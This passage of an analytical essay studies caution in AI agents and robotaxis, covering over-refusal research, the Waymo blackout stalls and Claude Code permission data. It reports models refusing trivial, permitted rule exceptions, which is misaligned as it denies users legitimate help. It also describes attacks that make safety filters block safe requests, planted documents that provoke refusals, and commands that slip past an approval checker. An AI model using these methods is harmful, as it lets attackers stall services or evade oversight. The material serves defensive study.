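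The researchers first ran 100 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B with no instructions about personality. In the second half of the solo rounds, these agents were more cautious than people. Their average position was 4.26, compared with 4.94 for people, and the predator caught them in 24 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for people. Their extra caution did not reduce their earnings in this game, which were slightly higher than people's (11.62 against 11.40 per round).

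The agents' caution was also easy to change. The team gave 800 more agents a short description of their attitude to risk. The predator caught those described as risk-averse in 15 per cent of solo rounds and those described as risk-seeking in 58 per cent. An agent's caution therefore depends on its prompt as much as on the model.

In pairs, people and agents both moved towards their partner's choices. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, but among agents the more cautious one did. When a risk-averse agent played with a risk-seeking one, their average joint position was 5.86, above the midpoint of the two types' solo averages (about 5.15). People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but agents did not detectably do so. If other models behave like this, a careful partner may restrain a bold agent less than the designer expects.

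Okada and colleagues showed that agents can resemble people on average without having the habits that limit people's risk-taking. However, they tested one model and never paired an agent with a person. Players in their game also learn the risk gradually, so the results don't show whether agents slow down in new situations.

### Rules that people would bend

An agent that copies people's decisions directly might avoid this problem. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested this with ten everyday rules and six degrees of violation for each. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than 10 dollars, and the cheapest bag costs 10.01. The study had 303 participants, and 92 per cent of those who saw this price would buy the flour. Most of the models' answers across the ten rules were refusals, however small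 the violation.

People's answers depended on the size of the violation. When asked about a pizza shop that delivers within 10 miles, 60 per cent said they would deliver to a customer 0.01 miles outside the limit, but only 9 per cent would deliver to one 15 miles outside it. The researchers grouped 13 models by developer and compared each group with people across the 60 combinations of rule and violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, did so in 48.

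Telling the models to reason by an ethical theory barely helped. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still wouldn't buy the flour, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. An agent that follows a rule for weighing outcomes can still decide badly if it can't tell how much each outcome matters.

The researchers then trained two models further on people's answers, either as a plain yes or no or with the person's explanation, which was typically a sentence or so long. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

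| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other rules | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o improved more when trained on 50 explained answers per rule than on 303 plain ones. For Gemini, plain answers worked slightly better. The GPT-4o comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's system rejected some of the training data and the two versions covered different sets of rules. Explanations may make a small number of examples more useful, but the study doesn't show that they are always necessary.

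The improvement carried over to rules that the models hadn't been trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also found that the trained models, like people, refused more often when the violation was more severe, which suggests that training hadn't just made the models more lenient about everything.

Unlike the evidence on human slowing, these results support human judgement as a design target. An unexpected sound slows people before they have considered what is at stake. The people in this study weighed the stakes, and bent a rule when keeping it would do more harm than breaking it slightly. A designer could therefore train an agent on people's decisions without reproducing their hesitation. The study didn't compare this training with an explicit rule that used good estimates. Such a rule would presumably lead the agent to buy the flour too.

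A model can match people's refusal rates and still decide badly. About 73 per cent of people would go against a shop's policy and accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn. A model that always accepted it would be 27 points away from the human rate, while a model that turned away 27 per cent of customers at random would match it. Some of the remaining gap between models and people may therefore be harmless, and some of the agreement may not be evidence of good decisions.

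The participants were also members of the American public rather than specialists, and they had to answer yes or no, whereas a real shopper could telephone the friend. The researchers accept that strict obedience is better where an exception would have serious legal or wider consequences. Jason Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent to make no more changes was such a rule. Training that teaches an agent to buy the flour might also teach it to reinterpret an instruction like Lemkin's, but the researchers did not test that.

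### Which design addresses which failure

The designs covered so far can prevent different failures. Some entries below are based on how a design works, because nobody has tested that design on language-model agents.

| Design | Not noticing the risk | Noticing and acting anyway | Stopping when action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause triggered by novelty or surprise | Helps if the danger looks new or breaks a prediction | Helps only if the pause leads to a better decision | Makes it worse when harmless work is unfamiliar |
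| Explicit rule with costs | Helps only if the estimates include the risk | Helps if the rule controls the action | Helps if the cost of stopping is realistic |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Helps with unprecedented events | Helps, because the design controls the action | Makes it worse, especially early on |
| Prompt that requires quitting | Helps by making the model look | Helps, at least in stronger models | Probably makes it worse |
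| Separate verifier | Helps by describing the action in general terms | Helps by rejecting the action | Untested here |
| Training on human decisions | Untested | Untested | Helps when a rule is too rigid |
| Permission check | Unnecessary for listed actions | Helps for listed actions | Makes it worse for harmless listed actions |

Acting despite a known danger looks like the easiest failure to reduce, because a firm instruction, a second copy of the model or a lock on the command can each make the agent more cautious using knowledge the model already has. Failing to notice the danger is harder to fix, because explicit rules, prompts and verifiers all depend on something in the system recognising it, and a permission check depends on somebody having foreseen it. Surprise and novelty are most useful here, as signals to check again when the estimate of risk may be wrong.

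These safety tests measure needless stopping less well than any other failure. A fairer test would give the same agent pairs of tasks that look alike but differ in danger, such as rebuilding a test database and rebuilding a live one, and let it ask a question in either case. An agent that stopped both times would then score no better than one that went ahead both times.

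## How others can exploit an agent's caution

Even a fair test of that kind assumes that nobody is trying to fool the agent. Once the agent is deployed, people learn what makes it stop, and some of them benefit from stopping it or keeping it going.

An attacker can delay or halt a cautious agent by setting off false alarms, without breaking into anything. They can also make a dangerous action look routine so that the agent doesn't become cautious. If a designer makes the triggers for caution less sensitive to block the first attack, the second becomes easier.

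### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel found that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood would disable it. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's taxi services, and demonstrated the trick in a TikTok video (Taylor 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). It urged others to join in before a state regulator's hearing on the expansion (Government Technology, *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?*). A member told Curry (2023, *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*) that residents had never consented to being "human guinea pigs".

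An NPR reporter watched two masked people run into the road, put a cone on a driverless car and cycle away. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (Classical WMHT, 2023) attributes dozens of such stops over a few months to the protesters' group, and somebody had to come and remove each cone. Despite the protest, the regulator voted 3 to 1 in August to let two driverless car companies carry passengers at all hours.

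Neither company told NPR why a cone disabled its cars. The software may have reacted to an obstacle, a blocked sensor or something unfamiliar, so the protest doesn't show that novelty stopped the cars. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied open-source driving data, said more generally that programmers make the cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and that the cars then sometimes fail to drive normally when it is safe.

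The smoke-detector principle doesn't account for people who cause false alarms on purpose. The animal in the earlier example lost 100 units by running a hundred times, and avoided one loss of 1,000. If somebody shakes the grass another 900 times, the animal loses 1,000 units by running, and would do just as well to ignore every rustle, including the one that signals real danger. Somebody who wants a real danger to go unnoticed can therefore provoke false alarms to try to get an agent's owner to switch its caution off.

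### Provoking a refusal

Language models often show caution by refusing requests. Many services also run a safety filter, a separate model that blocks requests it classifies as unsafe. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested whether adding a short piece of text could make such filters block harmless requests. With full access to the workings of Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, they could make it block over 97 per cent of safe requests by adding about 30 characters.

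An attacker who could only send requests and read the replies was less successful than one with full access, getting 51 to 87 per cent of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3 and under 16 per cent on GPT-4o. Either attacker would also need to insert text into other people's requests, through a separate security breach or deception. But the filters became easier to set off as they developed. The average success rate across seven versions of the full-access attack rose from 76 per cent on the first Llama Guard to 93 per cent on the third. Two published defences made the attack less successful, but with them the filters caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests.

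A more recent attack gives the model a reason to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied assistants that look up documents before answering. For each harmless question, they planted one document that made answering seem risky. The document contained no instructions, so a filter for hidden instructions usually let it through. Across three sets of questions, the nine models tested declined to answer an average of 62.1 per cent of the questions they answered without the planted document.

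The attacker didn't need access to the target model. Documents prepared using Llama-3-8B, a small open model, stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3 per cent of one set of questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which leads different models to treat similar content as too risky to discuss. By contrast, the text that Zhang and colleagues prepared using Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 per cent of requests to GPT-4o.

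More capable models weren't clearly better protected. After the filter for hidden instructions had screened the planted documents, GPT-5.2 declined 68 to 76 per cent of questions, depending on the set, compared with 53 to 61 per cent for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another strong model, declined 52 to 60 per cent. A model that acts on warnings will also act on false ones unless it has some way to check them.

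The same failure can occur without an attacker. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents could make models refuse benign questions, including medical and chemical ones. The refusal rate depended partly on the model and the amount of harmful text.

### A game of Chicken

People can take advantage of a cautious machine without tampering with it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analysed encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars as a game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and a collision is the worst outcome for both. Pedestrians usually hesitate because a human driver might not stop. If designers make a car avoid every collision, pedestrians no longer have that doubt and can step out whenever they like.

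Manufacturers have strong reasons to build cars this way. Maclean's noted that hitting a pedestrian would create enormous legal problems for the industry, and that some companies, including Volvo and Google, had promised to accept liability for collisions.

The payoffs below show how much caution it takes to make pushing worthwhile. Each cell gives the other party's payoff first and the agent's second:

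| | Agent yields | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Other party goes | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Other party yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that the agent yields. The other party can expect

from going: q × 1 − (1 − q) × 100

from yielding: −(1 − q) × 1

Suppose an agent and another party each choose whether to go or yield. If the agent always yields, the other party gains 1 each time by going, and the agent loses 1. If the other party would lose 100 in a collision, a 1 per cent chance that the agent won't yield is enough to remove the advantage of going. More generally, if the other party would lose H, the agent needs to go with probability 1/H. The agent's own loss in a collision doesn't affect this probability, because the threat only has to deter the other party.

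The remedy, refusing to yield some of the time, is harder to accept when the other party is a pedestrian. Some people will step out anyway because they are very young, can't see the car or aren't paying attention. Suppose a fleet has a million such encounters a year, and 1 in 100 pedestrians steps out anyway. Cars that refuse to yield 1 per cent of the time would then hit about 100 people a year, most of whom weren't trying to exploit the cars' caution.

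A smaller threat would be safer but harder to notice. If being hit is a million times worse than a short wait, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit is enough in theory to deter pedestrians. But somebody who stepped in front of ten of these cars every day for 70 years would have only about a 23 per cent chance of ever being hit. Nearly everybody would conclude from experience that the cars always stop. To deter people, the company would have to make the risk larger or announce that it had programmed its cars to drive at pedestrians occasionally. Human drivers pose a similar threat unintentionally, through inattention.

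The remedy may be fine in other settings. If two purchasing agents are holding out for a better price and neither yields, the result is a lost sale, so an agent can occasionally walk away without endangering anyone.

### What later evidence shows

Millard-Ball's prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his point that people who can't tell may wait to be sure a car has seen them. If human drivers fail to yield 5 per cent of the time and driverless cars always yield, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart does better by pushing in the game above only when more than 80 per cent of the cars are driverless.

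According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, Millard-Ball thinks driverless cars may encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, although the cars' strategic disadvantage may slow their adoption. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined a more pessimistic scenario, with Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. Whether a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car is exploiting it or just crossing the road depends on who ought to have priority. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) suggests that cities may need new traffic rules to settle this.

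In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a version of the remedy with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle that approached from the side. Whenever the person and the vehicle were likely to meet, the vehicle chose between full and half speed every half-second, using probabilities from a repeated form of the game Chicken.

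In this model, each side moves one or two squares per turn towards the point where their paths cross. If the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, the value of their position is

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

The four outcomes are the four combinations of each side going slow or fast. The software works backwards from the crossing point to find each side's best strategy. Both sides become more likely to yield as they approach, but neither ever becomes certain to, so a small threat always remains.

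Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the contested situations. They yielded, down to a distance of about a metre, much as the model predicts for people who regard a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds. The vehicle's settings used a figure of 100 seconds. In the simpler game above, if the other party lost only 3 in a collision, the agent would have to refuse to yield one time in three.

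This vehicle posed little danger to people because it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could cut the power. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose, and would have been less aggressive if the passenger had not been able to stop the vehicle. Three cases are very few, but in them people pushed harder because they knew somebody would stop it.

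Soni and Fox suggest that vehicles could rely on people's discomfort when a machine comes too close, a penalty that would be much milder than injury but more likely. This avoids planning for injuries, but it still means frightening people who may have done nothing wrong. The experiment also doesn't show how people behave on ordinary streets, because the researchers had participants walk at less than a third of their usual speed and kept both sides to straight lines. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore still needs a field test.

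### Making danger look routine

The best evidence for the second kind of exploitation comes from tests on pictures. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes too small for a person to see could mislead novelty detectors. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen unusual picture as more unusual than an ordinary one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

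Across 11 sets of pictures, one detector averaged 86.5 on untouched pictures and 0.3 on altered ones. The second score means it ranked the altered pictures almost exactly backwards, because the changes made unusual pictures look ordinary and ordinary ones look unusual. Someone could therefore use the same method to suppress a warning or trigger a false one.

The researchers then trained a detector on altered pictures, including artificial near misses such as a broken screw for a system that should recognise intact ones. It averaged 63.5 on altered pictures, a large improvement in resistance, but on one set it still scored only 14.9 under attack. On untouched pictures it averaged 83.7, while the best ordinary detector scored 90.1. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for detectors that learn from a handful of examples.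 Attacks reduced their scores from above 75 to between 21 and 34, and a defence brought them back to between 59 and 76.

Published accuracy scores often don't reflect this weakness. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection cover natural changes but not deliberate attacks.

These attacks were on image detectors, so the figures don't carry over to an agent that reads messages and runs commands. An attacker can't alter a command invisibly in the same way. But such an agent may have another weakness, which is repetition. Repetition reduces surprise in people, and it reduces novelty in the Golden Handcuffs design once a mentor has set the first precedents. Anyone who can supply a series of harmless precedents may therefore be able to make an agent less cautious before the harmful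 case arrives.

Habituation keeps people from being startled all day by the same noise. It would also help an agent that somebody was trying to stall with repeated false alarms, but it would make the agent less alert to real alarms.

### Whether explicit rules are harder to game

An explicit rule doesn't relax just because an action has become familiar, but it can relax if it relies on an estimate of danger that falls after a run of harmless cases. People can also plan around any threshold they know about. A rule that requires approval for payments above 1,000, for example, wouldn't catch ten payments of 900. Adding up payments to the same recipient over a month would catch them, but somebody has to think of that in advance. A cap on the probability of harm from each action has the same weakness.

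Explicit rules let designers work out which kind of exploitation would hurt them more. In the directory example, the owner loses 0.2 if somebody tricks the agent into asking about a directory that nobody needs, and 500 if they make the payroll directory look like scratch space and the agent deletes it. One hidden danger does as much damage as about 2,500 needless questions, so the owner should put up with a lot of nuisance to avoid it. The balance would be different for a car whose false alarms leave it blocking a fire engine.

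Keeping the threshold secret may not help much. The attack by Li and colleagues worked on models whose refusal criteria the attacker had never seen, because other models had similar criteria.

Random checks are more promising, and rely on the same reasoning as the threat in Chicken without putting anybody in physical danger. Suppose somebody gains G if a disguised action gets through and loses L if a check exposes it. Trying it no longer pays when the share of actions checked, r, satisfies

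r > G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 99, checking slightly more than 1 per cent of apparently routine actions is enough to deter exploitation. But checks deter only people whom the owner can identify and penalise, and the San Francisco protesters wore masks, which made them hard to identify. Checking so few actions is also a poor defence against irreparable harm, because an attacker may want to succeed only once.

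Whether an explicit rule does better depends mostly on where its numbers come from. Outsiders can often change how unfamiliar a situation looks, as the protesters did with a cone. They may find it harder to change what a backup system reports about its own files. But if the agent takes its numbers from documents that anybody can write, an attacker can falsify the stakes directly, as happened when planted documents made harmless answers look dangerous.

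### Defences

**Checking the source.** A stop signal from the owner deserves more weight than one from an unknown document. Li and colleagues tried several defences that judged the content of a document or the model's reply, without verifying who had written the document. These are the shares of questions that GPT-5.2 declined to answer in each of the three sets:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
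|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Checking the refusal again | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Rechecking the refusal hardly helped, because the planted document also gave a plausible reason for refusing. A second check based on the same evidence tends to repeat the mistake, so the check has to use an independent source.

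Ignoring every unverified warning would be a mistake too, since a stranger may be the first to notice a real danger. A designer could let anyone's warning pause the agent briefly, but require a trusted source to confirm the warning before the agent pauses for longer.

Provoking a false alarm achieves less if the agent doesn't stop completely in response. The vehicle in the crossing experiment yielded by halving its speed, so it kept moving. An agent working through a list of jobs could set one aside for review and continue with any that don't depend on it. An assistant that finds a suspicious warning could mention it to the user and answer from its other documents.

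Developers can also try to reduce needless refusals directly. Maskey and colleagues shifted a model's internal state towards patterns associated with safe answers, and report that it made fewer needless refusals but kept its legitimate ones. But any defence that makes a model less ready to refuse also needs testing against the second kind of exploitation.

**Limiting repeated triggers.** After several false alarms from one source, an agent could stop pausing for that source and send its alarms to a person for review. A single limit for all sources would be dangerous, because an attacker could use it up so that the agent ignores a real alarm. Reviewers can also be overloaded without an attack, as happened when driverless cars stalled across San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. Zhang and colleagues recommend that users who notice many failed requests inspect the system by hand,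 which at least treats a burst of refusals as a possible attack.

**Deterring false alarms.** Requiring people to identify themselves before they can stop an agent would discourage some abuse. Fining them for every false alarm would go too far, because honest people who act on a small chance of disaster will usually be wrong and would pay most of the fines. A penalty makes more sense for people who knowingly raise false alarms, but it requires evidence of intent. Putting a traffic cone on a self-driving car's hood is clearer evidence of intent than giving a mistaken warning.

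**Tying triggers to stakes.** In the earlier example, 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions were irreversible. If unfamiliarity triggers caution, an attacker who can make things look strange might hold up any of the 10,000. If caution depends on stakes, the attacker can hold up only the 200, unless they can also make a harmless action look irreversible. The agent therefore has to check the stakes for itself. Before it deletes a database, it should confirm with the backup system that a copy exists and restores properly, whatever a message or document says.

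## What excessive caution costs and who bears the cost

Every stop by a cautious agent has a downside, even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Stopping can delay work, leave it unfinished, take up the attention of the people who answer the agent's questions, or result in harm because the agent did nothing.

The delay caused by an agent's questions depends more on whether someone is there to answer than on how many it asks. Someone at their desk might answer twenty questions in ten minutes, but one question asked just after they go home holds up the work until morning. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked by default for approval before every file change and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes these settings as "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that they kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

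When an agent gives up, as some models often did in the quitting experiment, the work goes unfinished. If the task is harmless, quitting has no benefit to make up for that.

Human review can take a lot of attention, and the amount needed can differ between agents that seem equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 extra reviews, presumably because the first system was worse at predicting its own errors.

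Harm from inaction is easy to overlook because there is no bad action to trace it to. But it was visible in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road during a power outage and blocked traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless Waymo taxis had stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

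Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote assistant, a person who advises the car without driving it, to confirm that it can go. Waymo set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days on the road. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

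According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above their usual number, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the checks.

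City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The head of the city's emergency department said her crews had become "default roadside assistance". The Voice of San Francisco reported that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

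Waymo lost an evening's fares. Most of the remaining burden fell on people who hadn't ordered a Waymo, including drivers stuck behind the cars, crews who moved the cars, and whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

The cars mostly did what their designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. At the hearing, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to dark intersections. These explanations are compatible. On an ordinary day an assistant usually answers promptly, so a check takes little time and may prevent a crash. During the power cut the same check could leave a car blocking a junction, and it was far more disruptive because hundreds of other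 cars were following the same rule.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a company official as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Strictly speaking, this makes the cars less cautious, but a request that makes sense at a single broken light is probably of little use when the whole district is known to have lost power and dark signals are expected.

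The fix is specific to power cuts. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now ask for proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that gridlock involving Waymo cars during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations led the mayor to ask for statewide standards.

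### When every agent asks at once

A simple model of a queue shows how suddenly a help desk can fail. Say one person answers questions that arrive at random and take a minute each on average, with some quick and some slow. The average time from asking to getting an answer is

time to an answer = 1 / (questions the person can answer per hour − questions arriving per hour)

| Questions arriving per hour | Average time to an answer |
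|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing |

Going from 30 questions an hour to 54 adds eight minutes to the average response time, and going from 54 to 59 adds another fifty. A company that watches only this average may therefore get little warning before delays become long.

Delays grow when the same event prompts many agents to ask questions at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of asking a question in any given minute, independently of one another. Together they ask about ten questions a minute, and more than 20 in only about one minute in 600, so a team that can answer 20 a minute will nearly always keep up. If a single event makes all 1,000 agents ask at once, the same team needs 50 minutes to answer them, even if no further questions arrive. This is especially likely to happen with copies of one agent, because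 whatever confuses one copy is likely to confuse the rest.

Waymo's staffing depends on its cars needing help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote assistants on duty at about 70 worldwide, for 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December and all 70 had dealt only with the cars in the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars to look after. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

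*SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, sets a deadline for each question based on how long the action can still be undone. If the answer doesn't arrive in time, the system refuses the action. This works for a payment, which can usually stay unsent. It would not have helped in San Francisco, where the cars were already stuck at the junction and refusing to move would have kept them there. A deadline needs a fallback action that is safe in that place, such as pulling over before the junction. It also helps if one person's answer can serve every agent with the same question, as Waymo's blackout marking roughly does.

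### How often Claude Code asks, and what people answer

Programming agents provide much better data on everyday caution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude itself to classify them. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones.

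Few of the stops were about danger. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, and to seek approval for an action in only 11 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, so the rise in stops with complexity is only weak evidence of good judgement.

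People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also be attempting harder jobs that need more correction.

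Permission prompts come from the software around the model, not from the agent's own doubts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. Anthropic's older post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read at least some of what they are asked to approve, though plans may simply give them more to object to than commands do.

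An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

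The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people working on their own projects may catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

### Why automatic approval weakens asking

Asking protects people only if the answer depends on whether the action is dangerous. In the directory example, asking beats deleting once the probability p that somebody needs the directory is above 0.0004, as long as the owner always answers correctly. If the owner catches only a share c of the dangerous deletions and approves all the harmless ones, the condition becomes

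p > 0.0004 / c

The threshold rises to about 0.003 when c is 13.6 per cent and to 0.008 when c is 5 per cent. An agent that accounted for this would ask much less often, because most of its questions would no longer be worth the interruption. Otherwise, it would keep asking and treat each approval as confirmation that the deletion was safe.

More questions may also make the answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first C requests perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20 per cent. The requests came from a set of 125 agent actions, most of them difficult to judge. An automated check gave each action a risk score, and those above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer:

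| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed rate at which reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted that rate to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even at the start, so tiredness explains only part of the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another cause, automation bias, in which reviewers trust the system and stop forming their own view of the task.

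Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, has a separate model check each risky command. If the checker blocks a command, Claude Code tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. The testers also missed 110 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, and caught the other six. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but stressed the 11 per cent that the checker missed.

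The checker has its own trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a quick first look blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary commands and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a slower second look cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. If one command in a thousand oversteps, the second look prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous command it lets through. The second look is therefore worth adding if one such command does less damage than 780 needless blocks. That is surely true when the command deletes a test file, but it may not be when the command deletes a company's only customer database.

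In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action. Reflexive approvals could therefore also do harm later, because the checker may treat them as consent to actions the user never meant to allow.

### A careful agent and a bold one

So far, the people who lose out because of caution have mostly had no say in how much of it there is. A buyer choosing between two agents does have a say, but may not bear the losses if an agent causes an accident.

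Imagine that a careful agent completes 95 tasks a day and has one accident in every 10,000 tasks. A bold agent completes 100 tasks a day and has one accident in every 1,000. Both cost the same to hire, and an accident does as much damage as 500 tasks are worth. The careful agent's accidents cost an average of 95/10,000 × 500 = 4.75 task-values a day, and the bold agent's cost 100/1,000 × 500 = 50. If the buyer bears a share s of the damage, the two agents are worth

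careful: 95 − 4.75s

bold: 100 − 50s

The bold agent is the better buy when 5 > 45.25s, which means when s is below about 11 per cent.

| Share of damage the buyer bears | Careful agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| 50% | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| 100% | 90.3 | 50.0 |

The bottom row counts all the damage, so it is also the value to society. By that measure, the careful agent is worth 40 task-values a day more than the bold one. But a buyer who bears 5 per cent of the damage still prefers the bold agent, and would need a discount to accept the careful one.

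An agent can also be too cautious in this example. An agent with one accident per 100,000 tasks that completes only 45 a day is worth 44.8, less than the bold agent is worth even after subtracting the damage it causes.

### Liability, insurance and common standards

Liability makes a party to the transaction, not necessarily the buyer, pay for the damage. If the developer has to compensate victims, it must charge about 50 task-values a day more for the bold agent and 4.75 more for the careful one, and the buyer gets the figures in the bottom row. This fails if the developer can't pay. A company with assets worth only 50 task-values can cover a tenth of each accident, just below the 11 per cent needed to make the careful agent the better buy.

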